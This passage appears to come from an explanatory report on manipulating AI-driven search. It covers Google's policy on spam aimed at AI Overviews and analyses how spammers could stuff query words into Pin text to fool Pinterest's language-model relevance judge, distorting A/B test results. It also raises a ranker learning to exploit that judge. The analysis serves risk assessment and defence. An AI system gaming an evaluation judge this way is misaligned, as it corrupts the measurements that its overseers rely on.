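Google updated its spam policies on May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* (Schwartz) compares the old and new definitions of spam. The old one covered attempts to manipulate rankings, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land describes the change as a clarification that introduces no new rules. The new wording gives Google a clearer basis for penalising a page like Germain's, but it doesn't show that Google's systems can now recognise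 one.

### A relevance judge in use at Pinterest

Pinterest uses a language model to grade search results in A/B tests. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, a version of XLM-RoBERTa-large trained on about 2.6 million pairs of queries and Pins (the site's posts) that people had graded from 1 to 5. Its grade matches the human grade in 73.7% of cases and is within one grade in 91.7%. It can label 150,000 pairs in half an hour on one graphics card. With larger samples and a better choice of queries, Pinterest can now detect changes in relevance as small as 0.25%, compared with 1.3% to 1.5% before.

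Much of the text the model grades comes from users, including Pin titles, descriptions and the names of boards where people have saved the Pin. A spammer could therefore add query words to that text. The model processes the query and the Pin's text together and outputs one of five grades, so it is less like GPT-4o than like the pointwise rerankers that pasted queries often fooled. An injected instruction would probably do little, because the model has no prompt to override. A repeated query isn't always a sign of manipulation, because the model's normal input includes popular queries that have led people to the Pin. Wang and colleagues report no tests on manipulated Pins.

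A spammer would gain little directly, because these grades are used to evaluate experiments and do not decide what a user sees. The risk is that Pinterest adopts a worse version of its search because that version shows more stuffed Pins and the model overrates them. Pinterest's score covers the top 25 results and gives more weight to higher ranks. If the model gives an irrelevant Pin in first place a 5 instead of a 2, that query's score rises by about 0.07. If the average score were 0.8 (an invented figure), a false gain of 0.25% would require this error in nearly 3% of one version's queries and none of the other's. That would take a large spam campaign or a change to the search that happens to favour stuffed Pins.

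Pinterest still uses human labels for experiments that change the relevance ranking model, to avoid possible bias. This keeps the LLM judge out of the comparisons where a ranker could most easily learn to exploit it. The risk would be greater if Pinterest also trained its rankers on the judge's grades. Wang and colleagues call the judge a "relevance teacher model" in one caption, which suggests that Pinterest does this, but they describe only its role in evaluation.
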